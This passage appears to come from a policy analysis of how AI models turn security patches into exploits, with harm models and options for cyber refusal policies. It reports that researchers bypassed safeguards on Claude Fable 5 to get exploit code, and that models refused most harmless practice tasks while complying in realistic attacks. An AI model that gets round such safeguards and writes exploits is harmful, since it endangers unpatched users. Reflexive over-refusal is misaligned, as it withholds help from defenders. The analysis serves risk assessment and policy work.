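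Experts might also exploit some of the 13 flaws that Mythos Preview could not. Without expert attempts, nobody knows whether the model missed possible exploits or none exist. Cost is one obstacle, since paying 21 experts $50 an hour for eight working days each would come to $67,200, over four times what the model's exploits cost.

Microsoft's ratings are a weak substitute. The company had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, compared with 5 of the other 7. But the ratings are about exploits, so a proof of concept that only causes a crash is not evidence against them. A better counterexample is that the model gained full control using one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

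A novice group would test a different claim, Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that a lone operator without specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their own results are more modest, as the model exploited 8 of 21 flaws from two months of patches for $15,700. The researchers also did some expert work in advance, preparing the reconstructed code, setting up Windows to crash at once when a memory error occurred, and writing scripts to test each attempt. A novice would have to do this or get an agent to do it, and then tell a real exploit from a false one. Novices without a model would almost certainly exploit none of the 21 flaws, so most of the participants should go into the group that has the model.

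The safeguards were off, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer would get. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on another set of flaws by restoring OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked the model before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

The Firefox exploits also worked only against the stand-alone engine, without the browser's sandbox. On both systems, an attacker would still have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

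One study has something close to a matched baseline, although the baseline is software instead of people. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Linux kernel patches to an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max and compared it with SyzDirect, a fuzzer that uses the patch to steer its inputs. The agent reproduced 57 of 85 flaws (67%), taking 17 minutes on average when it succeeded. SyzDirect had reproduced 42 of the 100 flaws from which those 85 came, taking almost 12 hours on average.

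Some of SyzDirect's 42 successes may be among the 15 flaws that Pu and colleagues had to leave out, so SyzDirect reproduced between 27 and 42 of the remaining 85, or 32% to 49%. The agent's uplift over SyzDirect is therefore between 18 and 35 percentage points, and it applies only to proofs of concept.

### Repeats by other researchers and later models

Anthropic was testing its own models, so results from outsiders matter. Wijayadi and colleagues came closest to repeating the Windows test. They took 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects and gave agents only the old and new compiled programs, with no advisory. GPT-5.6 produced proofs of concept for 88 flaws and exploits for 20. Claude Opus 5 produced proofs of concept for 85 and exploits for 6. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced proofs of concept for 64 and no exploits.

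Models from three companies could usually recover the triggering input from compiled code but usually failed to build an exploit. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs with standard defences, GPT-5.6 could exploit only 2 of the 20 it had exploited before.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models the patches for 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but withheld the reference proofs of concept and kept the usual defences on. Mythos Preview ran its own code on the engine for 18 of the flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, for one flaw and only inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

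Mythos Preview cost $204 a run. With three runs at each of the 41 flaws, that comes to about $1,400 for each of the 18 exploits, compared with $2,000 for each Windows exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, which suggests that skilled people still find the work hard enough to need a large reward.

This result is only partly independent, because Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave Lee and Brumley the transcripts to check (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). A V8 patch may also contain a unit test that reveals the triggering input, which is how Wang, Schiller and colleagues obtained some of their triggering inputs. The exploits are harder to attribute to such tests. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built a more reliable exploit than any known public one, using an approach that Lee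 had privately discussed with another exploit's author and dismissed as too complex.

Later models do even better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs. In another test, Anthropic gave models known crashes from Firefox 147 and asked them for exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 runs and Opus 5 in 131.

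The Firefox result is weak evidence about whether a model can recover missing details, because the model started with the crashes and could choose the most promising one. Mythos 5.1 may also have remembered details from its training data, which runs to June 2026, four months after Mozilla released the fixes. Opus 5's exploit rate was 52% here but 6% on Wijayadi and colleagues' tasks, which is a good reason not to quote a single rate for a model.

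### Which withheld details still protect users

Researchers have removed or added details to see how much each one helps a model. When Pu and colleagues removed the commit messages, the notes in which developers explain a change, their agent's success rate on 100 Linux kernel flaws fell from 56% to 39%. The messages helped even when they didn't explain how to trigger the flaw. Without them, the agent had to infer the cause from the code alone, and wrong inferences about the cause were already the most common reason for its persistent failures. In one case, the patch pointed to one kind of object in memory, but the flaw damaged another.

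The patch itself seems to help with exploits too. On 20 of Wijayadi and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited two programs when it had only the old version and five when it also had the patched one. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents the description and patch for known kernel flaws, with or without a proof of concept. The agents had to produce one building block of an exploit, such as control over a chosen part of memory. For Claude Opus 4.6, the proof of concept raised success from 1 to 8 of 20 Windows tasks (35 percentage points) and from 14 to 23 of 25 Linux tasks (36 points). Withholding the proof of concept was therefore still a serious obstacle for that model.

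A missing triggering input is probably a much smaller obstacle for a stronger model. Mythos Preview worked out a triggering input for 18 of Xiao and colleagues' 21 Windows flaws, so publishing the finders' inputs would have given it one it lacked in only three cases. A finder's input might be easier to build on than the model's own, but the model no longer depends on it. Analysts can now make this kind of recovery routine. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* describes an agent that prepares data for a larger test by turning security updates into dated reports on the cause and impact of the flaws they fix.

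A triggering input alone often isn't enough to build an exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a triggering input and a description, but no patch, for each of 898 flaws, and it exploited 157 of them (17%) within two hours. When the researchers turned on standard defences for those 157, it could still exploit 45.

Keeping a finished exploit private therefore still has some value. In Xiao and colleagues' test, it would have kept exploits for up to 13 of the 21 Windows flaws and 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws from an attacker with Mythos Preview. For an attacker with Opus 4.8, the limits are all 21 Windows flaws and 16 Firefox flaws. These are upper limits because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. The attacker could have rebuilt the other exploits from the patches, so withholding them would have gained users only hours.

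This weakens the case for long waits between a patch and the full details. Anthropic's wait is normally 45 days and is due to fall to 30 for flaws it reports from January 2027. The wait still hinders attackers who have no strong model, and it protects defenders from flaws that strong models can't exploit. But defenders also go without the details during the wait, and it protects them less than it did when reading patches was a rare skill.

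Shortening the patch gap helps against both kinds of attacker. Mythos Preview took less than an hour to produce its first Firefox exploit, and the fix for that bug was public 18 days before Mozilla released it to users. Mozilla has since started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Linux has a longer chain of suppliers, and Pu and colleagues note that a kernel fix often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people use.

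Developers could also write vaguer commit messages, since Pu and colleagues' agent scored 17 points lower without the messages. But the people who maintain other versions of Linux rely on these messages to decide which fixes to copy. They already overlook some security fixes for more than half a year, and vaguer messages would probably make that more common.

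## Turning success rates into expected harm

An exploit does no damage until someone uses it on a machine that is still vulnerable. A model that raises attackers' success rate by 20 percentage points may therefore add a lot of harm or almost none. The amount depends on when attackers get the exploit, how many machines are still unpatched, how many attackers use it and how often, how many attempts defenders stop, and how much damage each successful attack does.

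### Exposure after the exploit arrives

Take the browser flaw again, with illustrative figures. Every machine is vulnerable when the patch comes out on day 0, and the unpatched share then halves every 7 days. An attacker who gets an exploit on day 1 can use it from then on against whatever is still unpatched, so the opportunity is the area under the patching curve from day 1 onwards. The unit is the fleet-day, which is one day with every machine exposed, or two days with half of them exposed. If the exploit arrives on day *a* and the half-life is *h* days, then:

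> exposure = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−a / h)

| Exploit arrives | Exposure, 7-day half-life | Exposure, 180-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 9.15 fleet-days | 258.7 fleet-days |
| Day 3 | 7.50 | 256.7 |
| Day 30 | 0.52 | 231.4 |

A model that produces the exploit on day 1 adds 9.15 − 0.52 = 8.63 fleet-days if the attacker would otherwise have had it on day 30. The same output adds only 1.64 fleet-days if the attacker would otherwise have had it on day 3.

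With a 180-day half-life, as for devices that are hard to patch, having the exploit on day 1 instead of day 30 adds about 27 fleet-days, close to the maximum of 29 that a 29-day head start could add. The relative increase is only 12%, compared with almost eighteenfold for the fast-patching machines, because the slow-patching devices would have been heavily exposed even if the exploit had arrived on day 30. The absolute increase is the better guide to the number of extra victims.

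In a real trial, attackers get the exploit on different dates, so the evaluator should calculate the exposure for each date and then average the results. If half the attackers get the exploit on day 1 and half on day 30, the average exposure is 4.83 fleet-days. Calculating exposure from the average date, day 15.5, gives 2.18 fleet-days, less than half the correct answer.

Real patching is slower than the 7-day example and doesn't follow a single exponential. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives the 2025 curve for flaws on CISA's list and calls the area under it "Risk Mass". The unpatched share halves about every 16 days for the first three weeks and about every 47 days afterwards. If we draw straight lines between Qualys' data points, an exploit on day 1 instead of day 30 adds about 14 fleet-days, and one on day 1 instead of day 3 adds about 1.6. The curve starts at CISA's listing,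 which may come well after the patch. Browsers that update themselves are probably patched faster.

The 180-day case also has some support. *Aftershock* (2026), which tracked fixes from the Linux kernel to Android devices, found eight flaw-device pairs for which a patch eventually reached users. All eight patches took more than 60 days, and four took more than 180. The sample is tiny and leaves out devices that never got the fix, so the true half-life may be longer.

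### Attackers, attempts, detection and damage

Exposure measures opportunity. To get from there to harm, suppose each attacker with a working exploit tries it on *k* machines a day, picked at random from the whole fleet. Defenders stop a share *d* of the attempts that would otherwise work, and each success does *D* dollars of damage. With *n* such attackers:

> expected harm = n × k × exposure × (1 − d) × D

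The success rate from a trial affects *n*. If 20 attackers try to build the exploit, and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 30%, *n* rises from 2 to 6. This success rate should have no deadline, or a very late one, because the exposure term already gives late exploits less weight. An evaluator who used the success rate within eight days would count lateness twice.

Suppose each attacker makes 50 attempts a day, defenders stop 80% of them, and each success costs the victim $10,000. These figures are also illustrative.

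> with the model, day 1: 6 × 50 × 9.15 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $5.5 million
>
> without the model, day 30: 2 × 50 × 0.52 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $0.1 million

The model adds about $5.4 million in expected harm. It tripled the success rate, but expected harm rose more than fiftyfold because the exploits also arrived earlier. The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Harm added | Evidence for the input |
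|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival without the model | Day 30 | Day 3 | $4.0 million | Data on the first known attack by anyone, little on particular attackers |
| Arrival with the model | Day 1 | Day 5 | $3.6 million | Tests of models working alone |
| Patching half-life | 7 days | 180 days | $109 million | Good data for large organisations, thin for devices |
| Attackers with an exploit, with the model | 6 | 12 | $10.9 million | Mostly a guess |
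| Attempts per attacker per day | 50 | 500 | $54 million | A guess |
| Share of attempts stopped | 80% | 95% | $1.3 million | A guess, since failed attacks rarely become public |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $100,000 | $54 million | Some data on known incidents, poor data on the largest losses |

Several of the inputs that most affect the estimate have almost no data behind them, so a dollar figure like this could be off by a factor of ten or more. The ratio of harm with the model to harm without it is more reliable if the model doesn't change the number of attempts, the chance of detection or the damage per successful attack, because those terms then cancel out. The model may change them, though, because an agent can make far more attempts than a person and may also be easier to notice, as Yu and colleagues' trial suggested.

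The formula also assumes that attackers don't run out of new machines to attack. It would fail badly for a worm like Code Red, which makes more attempts as it spreads and infects most of its victims within hours.

### When attackers already have an exploit

Attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Qualys reports that attackers had an exploit for a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before the flaw was disclosed, and that organisations then took 137 days on average to fix it. A model that reads patches can't speed up that first exploit, so a measure based on the first attack would show no uplift.

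But the model may increase the number of attackers. Suppose two groups already have an exploit for the browser flaw on day 0. With the 7-day half-life, each has 10.1 fleet-days of opportunity left, or 20.2 in total. Five other attackers can start only once they have built an exploit from the patch. If they finish on day 30, they add 5 × 0.52 = 2.6 fleet-days. If the model lets them finish on day 1, they add 5 × 9.15 = 45.7, and the total rises from 22.8 to 65.9.

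Nearly tripling the opportunity doesn't necessarily triple the harm. Some of the new attackers will break into machines that earlier attackers already control, although a ransomware gang does different damage from a spy who got there first. Defenders may also patch faster once they know about the attacks. The number of later attackers is a guess in any particular case, but Bilge and Dumitras measured a growth in attacks after disclosure that suggests it can be large.

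### Risk models built from expert estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the missing inputs systematically. Their nine risk models cover attacks from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a leading state conducting espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success to get an expected annual loss in dollars.

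To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed the attacker must complete every step, so the chances multiply. If four steps each work 80% of the time and a fifth works 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain to work increases this only to 5%, while one that makes the hard step work 50% of the time increases it to 20%.

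The baseline without AI comes from threat reports, past cases and expert review. For the version with AI, experts looked at tasks from the benchmarks BountyBench and Cybench (a set of 40 hacking exercises) and estimated what each input would become if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. One scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, needed 50 estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and only nine agreed, so for the other eight scenarios they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. A computer then drew values at random from the estimated ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to get a range for the total loss.

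The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increases, so a test that measures only the chance of success will miss part of the effect. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the very large losses and lowered the average. The narrower ranges have nothing to do with attackers, so the drop is weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

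Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and their differences show how uncertain the totals are. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the risk estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

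Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders don't respond. Models have also improved much since October 2025, so the paper's estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task probably fit current models better than the headline results do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, mentions that evaluators could instead place each risk in bands spanning orders of magnitude, without giving a precise probability. Using bands seems more honest when two ways of asking the same question can produce answers that differ tenfold.

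The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk thresholds are hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain, and that most developers use capability thresholds. It recommends stating a threat model's assumptions explicitly and looking for the steps that hold attackers back.

### Which stages hold attackers back

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for those steps by estimating the cost of each stage of an attack. Ten security experts at Google studied 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated how many days of work and how much money a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

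| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the exploit and other malicious code) | 9 of 13 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing data or causing damage) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using the exploit on the target) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
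| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much a model can save an attacker by helping with one stage. If only weaponization became free, an average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times as many attacks. If only exploitation became free, the budget would pay for 11% more attacks. These savings raise the number of attempts in the harm formula.

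The calculation suits a well-funded group better than a novice. A novice may be unable to build an exploit however much they spend, so a model that builds one makes an otherwise impossible attack possible. The researchers also chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, and six of the 13 had only one expert's estimate, with a second expert commenting on it. A criminal who uses one browser exploit against thousands of strangers probably spends much less on studying each target, so the exploit would account for a larger share of the cost and help with it would matter more.

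### How faster patching can offset faster exploits

The same model that helps an attacker read a patch can help an administrator check which machines need it, test that it breaks nothing, and confirm that it worked. All of this speeds up patching.

In the browser example, a model that brings the exploit forward from day 3 to day 1 raises exposure from 7.50 to 9.15 fleet-days. Defenders can return exposure to 7.50 by cutting the patching half-life from 7 days to 5.85, which means patching half the machines only about a day sooner. Exposure would also fall to about 7.50 if the owners of a third of the machines halved their half-life to 3.5 days and the rest stayed at 7.

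Larger gains for attackers are much harder to offset. If the model brings the exploit forward from day 30 to day 1, the half-life would have to fall to about 20 hours to keep the harm unchanged. The half-life also has to fall further if more attackers have the exploit. If the exploit moves from day 3 to day 1 and the number of attackers who have it rises from 2 to 6, the half-life has to fall to 2.3 days.

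For the slow devices, cutting the half-life from 180 days to 161 offsets even the 29-day gain. But part of this benefit comes years later, so if the evaluator counts only attacks in the first year, the half-life has to fall to about 140 days to offset the same gain.

Recent changes in patching speed have been larger than some of these. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the share of known exploited flaws still open 28 days after CISA listed them rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. If patching follows a simple exponential curve, the half-life rose from about 15 days to 18.5. For an exploit that arrives on day 3, the slowdown adds about 5 fleet-days, nearly three times what an attacker would have gained in 2024 by having the exploit on day 1 instead of day 3. Verizon's annual breach report also shows slower patching, with the median time to patch a flaw fully rising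 from 32 days to 43 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

Abbasi attributes the slowdown to the number of cases, which grew by 78% in a year. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it stayed at 9 days. A model that handles more cases at once could therefore help more than one that speeds up each fix.

Expected harm also depends on which part of the defenders' work gets faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) multiplied the share of machines still unpatched on each day by the chance that an exploit exists by then. It assumed that owners take about 100 days to install half of all patches. The exploitable share peaked at 41% on day 55. Writing patches instantly made little difference, because developers already write most of them quickly. CSET's one-page summary of the same title reports that installing patches five times faster would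 cut the peak by about 25%. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more machines would be exposed on day 100 than without it.

For an N-day, Lohn and Jackson's result is the relevant one, because the vendor has already written and tested the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with it, having found that writing and testing patches were the AI abilities that mattered most. But that study held installation speed fixed, and its contest starts before anyone has found the flaw. Its model also supports Lohn and Jackson's result, because attackers in it stop working from patches if every machine has the update within about 16 days, instead of the 63 days assumed to be typical.

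Their model also suggests that the balance can change even when both sides have the same AI. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When only defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the previous model, it fell to 0.26. These rates come from estimates by GPT-5.1 playing five experts, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but the discovery of flaws becomes the limiting step and the number of exploits grows without bound.

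Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides some evidence from a real head start. In April 2026, the programme gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that couldn't use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

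The share fell because many more flaws were disclosed while the number exploited didn't change. It's encouraging that the extra disclosures brought no detectable increase in exploitation, but attackers didn't have Mythos Preview during this period, so the result may not hold once they have a model as good. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches, and more than doubling the number of patches adds to the volume that slowed organisations down in 2025.

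## Setting a refusal policy from the measurements

Refusing the browser user on day three may keep an exploit from an attacker, or it may stop an administrator from discovering that an update failed. The model usually can't tell which of them is asking, so a developer has to set one policy for everyone who sends the same kind of request. The estimate of expected harm covers only attackers, so the policy also needs an estimate of what defenders lose when the model refuses.

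### The break-even share

Let *m* be the share of attackers among the users who send a certain request. Let *H* be the harm that answering adds per attacker, and *B* the benefit that a refusal takes from each defender. Answering does more good than harm if:

> (1 − m) × B > m × H

The two sides are equal when attackers make up this share of users:

> break-even share = B / (B + H)

If the real share is lower, the developer should answer. If it is higher, the developer should refuse or add conditions.

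This example uses the browser flaw on day three and invented figures. Without the model, an attacker has a 10% chance of building an exploit, which would be ready on day 30. With the model, the chance is 30% and the exploit would be ready on day 4. The attacker would then have 6.80 fleet-days of exposure left, compared with 0.52 on day 30. As in the earlier harm estimate, the attacker makes 50 attempts a day, defenders stop 80% of them, and each success does $10,000 of damage.

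> with the model: 0.30 × 50 × 6.80 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $204,000
>
> without the model: 0.10 × 50 × 0.52 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $5,200

*H* is therefore about $200,000. A defender who gets the proof of concept saves five hours of work at $50 an hour, and has a 5% chance of catching a failed update that would have cost $10,000. *B* is $250 + $500 = $750.

> break-even share = 750 / (750 + 200,000) = 0.37%

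The developer should answer everyone only if fewer than about one user in 270 is an attacker. If 2% are attackers, then 1,000 users include 20 attackers, who do $4 million of extra damage, and 980 defenders, who gain $735,000.

This assumes that a user who gets the proof of concept can also get the model to finish the exploit. Suppose instead that the model stops at the proof of concept, and that this raises the attacker's chance only to 15% and brings the exploit forward only to day 10. *H* then falls to about $51,000, and the break-even share rises to 1.4%. A partial answer can therefore be worth giving even when the full exploit is not.

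The result depends on the harm estimate, which could easily be off by a factor of ten. In the main example, that puts the break-even share of attackers anywhere from 0.04% to 3.6% of users. If 2% of users are attackers, the calculation favours refusing but isn't conclusive, whereas a share of 10% is far enough above the range to justify refusing.

The share of attackers is also hard to estimate. A developer could review a sample of conversations and count the accounts it later bans, but it would miss attackers who behave like ordinary users. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) rate how often legitimate users are likely to send a request, but suggest that the ratio of offensive to defensive use, which the break-even rule requires, might be more informative.

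Refusals don't stop everyone, either. Some participants in RAND's trial kept rephrasing their requests after a refusal, and attackers may be more persistent than defenders. If refusals stop 90% of defenders but only half of attackers, the break-even share rises from 0.37% to 0.67%.

### If attackers can use another model

Critics of refusals argue that open-weight models will soon give attackers the same help. OpenAI also thinks advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay concentrated in a few places. The critics are right that *H* falls to nearly zero where an equally good model is already available.

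An incident in June 2026 shows how a developer can check this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that were asked to write the demonstration code succeeded. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but its method is right because it compares the model with what attackers could already use.

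The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the behaviour. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. If the added harm was as small as Anthropic found, the block hindered defenders while protecting almost nobody, though it may have been necessary to get the controls lifted.

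Even so, the existence of another model doesn't automatically favour answering, because defenders can use it too. Suppose an open-weight model already gives attackers and defenders 90% of the help. *H* falls to $20,000 and *B* to $75, so the break-even share is still 0.37%. The decision matters a tenth as much but stays the same. The objection holds if attackers switch models more readily than defenders do, which is plausible because many companies restrict which models their staff may use.

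How much a refusal protects people also depends on what other models can do today. If most machines will be patched against a flaw within two weeks, an open-weight model that catches up in six months won't help someone attack them through it. Open-weight models can already write many proofs of concept on a single graphics card, but every exploit in the patch tests came from an Anthropic or OpenAI model. Refusing to write exploits therefore probably still protects people, while refusing to write proofs of concept protects them much less.

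### Answering whatever is public

A model can't measure the share of attackers, so a practical policy has to rely on information the model can observe or look up. The simplest policy is to answer any question about a public vulnerability. This requires a search to check whether the vulnerability is currently public, because the model's training data are months old.

This policy fails when a model derives something new from public information, as Mythos Preview did when it built exploits from Firefox patches. A stricter version would allow an answer only if the requested item itself is public, so a user could get help with a published exploit but not with a new one built from a patch.

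A model cannot recognize which details are under embargo, meaning that a finder or vendor is keeping them private until an agreed date. A secret triggering input looks like any other file, and Anthropic's ledger doesn't help before a flaw is disclosed. Giving the model a list of secrets could make things worse, because if it refused to discuss one particular function in OpenSSL, an attacker would know where to look.

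If a patch is recent and a search finds no working exploit, the policy can treat the exploit as withheld, so the model needs to know only what is public. The search will sometimes miss a published exploit, and a defender will then get an unnecessary refusal. No similar check works before a patch exists, because a user searching open-source code may find a flaw that someone else has already reported privately, and only the people handling that report would know.

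### Refusing by type of content

A policy can also allow explanations and refuse exploits. This needs the least outside information, because a classifier can judge the request and the answer by themselves. Anthropic uses this approach for Fable 5 and sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, avoiding detection | Block |
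| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, managing patches, questions about historical vulnerabilities | Allow |

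When the classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of all sessions, including correct blocks. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the rate among security sessions could be much higher. If security work made up 10% of sessions, blocks in 4% of all sessions could affect up to 40% of security sessions.

Classifying requests by content means treating an exploit for a two-year-old flaw the same as one for a flaw patched this week, even if anyone can download the older one. Attackers can also split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and the wording of a request can matter more than its substance. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for the same actions with a different opening.

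Linder and colleagues propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how harmful that attack would be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users send such requests. For example, standard catalogues of attack methods give the same label to making a program start automatically on Windows and on a Cisco Meraki network device. But their experts rated the Windows request as low risk, fairly easy and quite common, and the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and uncommon.

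This is a clear improvement on banning whole topics, but it doesn't directly measure the baseline, which is what an attacker could do without the model. It uses the level of expertise an answer requires as a proxy, because an easy answer adds little to an internet search. A difficult answer may also add little, since a novice may need only a minute to download an exploit that took an expert weeks to write. Linder and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between the user's ability and the model's answer, but note that a single request rarely reveals what the user can do. Searching for existing exploits would take little effort and supply part of the missing baseline.

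### Waiting until machines are patched

A policy based on a patch's age follows the harm calculation more closely. Under it, the model refuses to write a proof of concept or an exploit until most machines have updated, and then helps anyone. This requires the model to identify the flaw, the patch date, and how fast owners update that product.

No single cut-off works for every product. Suppose the developer decides to help once the remaining exposure falls below one fleet-day. That takes 23 days for the browser, where the unpatched share halves every 7 days, and almost four years for slow devices, where it halves every 180 days. A 30-day rule would be about right for the browser but far too short for slow devices. The model may also fail to recognise the flaw when a user pastes in changed code without naming the product.

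The policy also blocks defenders when they need help most. Administrators want to test an update in the days after installing it, when attackers can do the most damage with the same test.

People who favour full disclosure can reasonably object that this policy repeats the secrecy they opposed. A model following it would have refused der Mouse, who needed technical details to check machines that no vendor supported. The best reply is that the vendor has already released the patch, so refusing to write an exploit doesn't remove the public pressure that Schneier thought vendors needed. The objection is much stronger against a model that refuses to search a user's own code, because flaws that nobody finds stay unfixed. Der Mouse would still be refused, which is a good reason to let individuals, not only companies, apply for wider access.

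### Restricting by target

A developer could instead tell the model to refuse attacks on certain systems. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Gray Swan, proposes sorting targets into three groups. An agent should always refuse to attack "red" targets, which are government, healthcare, power and transport systems. It should always help with "green" targets, such as practice exercises. All other targets are "yellow", and whether the agent should help depends on the context. Because a user's claims may be false, the agent should examine the target before deciding.

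Jones and colleagues tested eight models on websites linked to the four red sectors. In one test, the agent saw bare demonstration pages under the addresses of real websites. Refusing was a mistake there because nothing real was at risk. In another test, the agent saw copies of real websites with realistic vulnerable pages added, and refusing was correct.

| Model | Refused on simple test pages | Refused in realistic settings |
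|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | At most 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | At most 5% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | At most 5% |

Six of the eight models refused at least 70% of the harmless tasks, and six refused almost none of the realistic ones. A model examined the website and then refused in only 18 of the 800 realistic runs.

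The models had often noticed that the websites were real. When Jones and colleagues showed Opus 4.5 what it had seen on its first visit and asked about it, the model identified a real website 85% of the time, yet it had refused none of the tasks. On the simple pages, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the address as one reason for refusing, taking it as proof that the website was real. The address can't be the only cause, since both tests showed real addresses. The instructions also differed, and Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than on what the agent found.

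All eight models are now out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the large gap between the two Gray Swan tests is a good reason to distrust any refusal rate from simple prompts. Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on the simple pages, which would have suggested that refusals removed all of *H*, but they removed none of it in the realistic test.

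A target rule also doesn't cover the browser case, because an attacker can build and test the whole exploit on a private copy of the browser and choose a victim later without the model. The rule is more useful for agents that act directly on other people's systems.

### More help for verified users

The remaining approach is to sort users before they ask. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the programme's later expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has a similar programme, which it divided into three tiers in October 2026.

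| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered |
|---|---|---|
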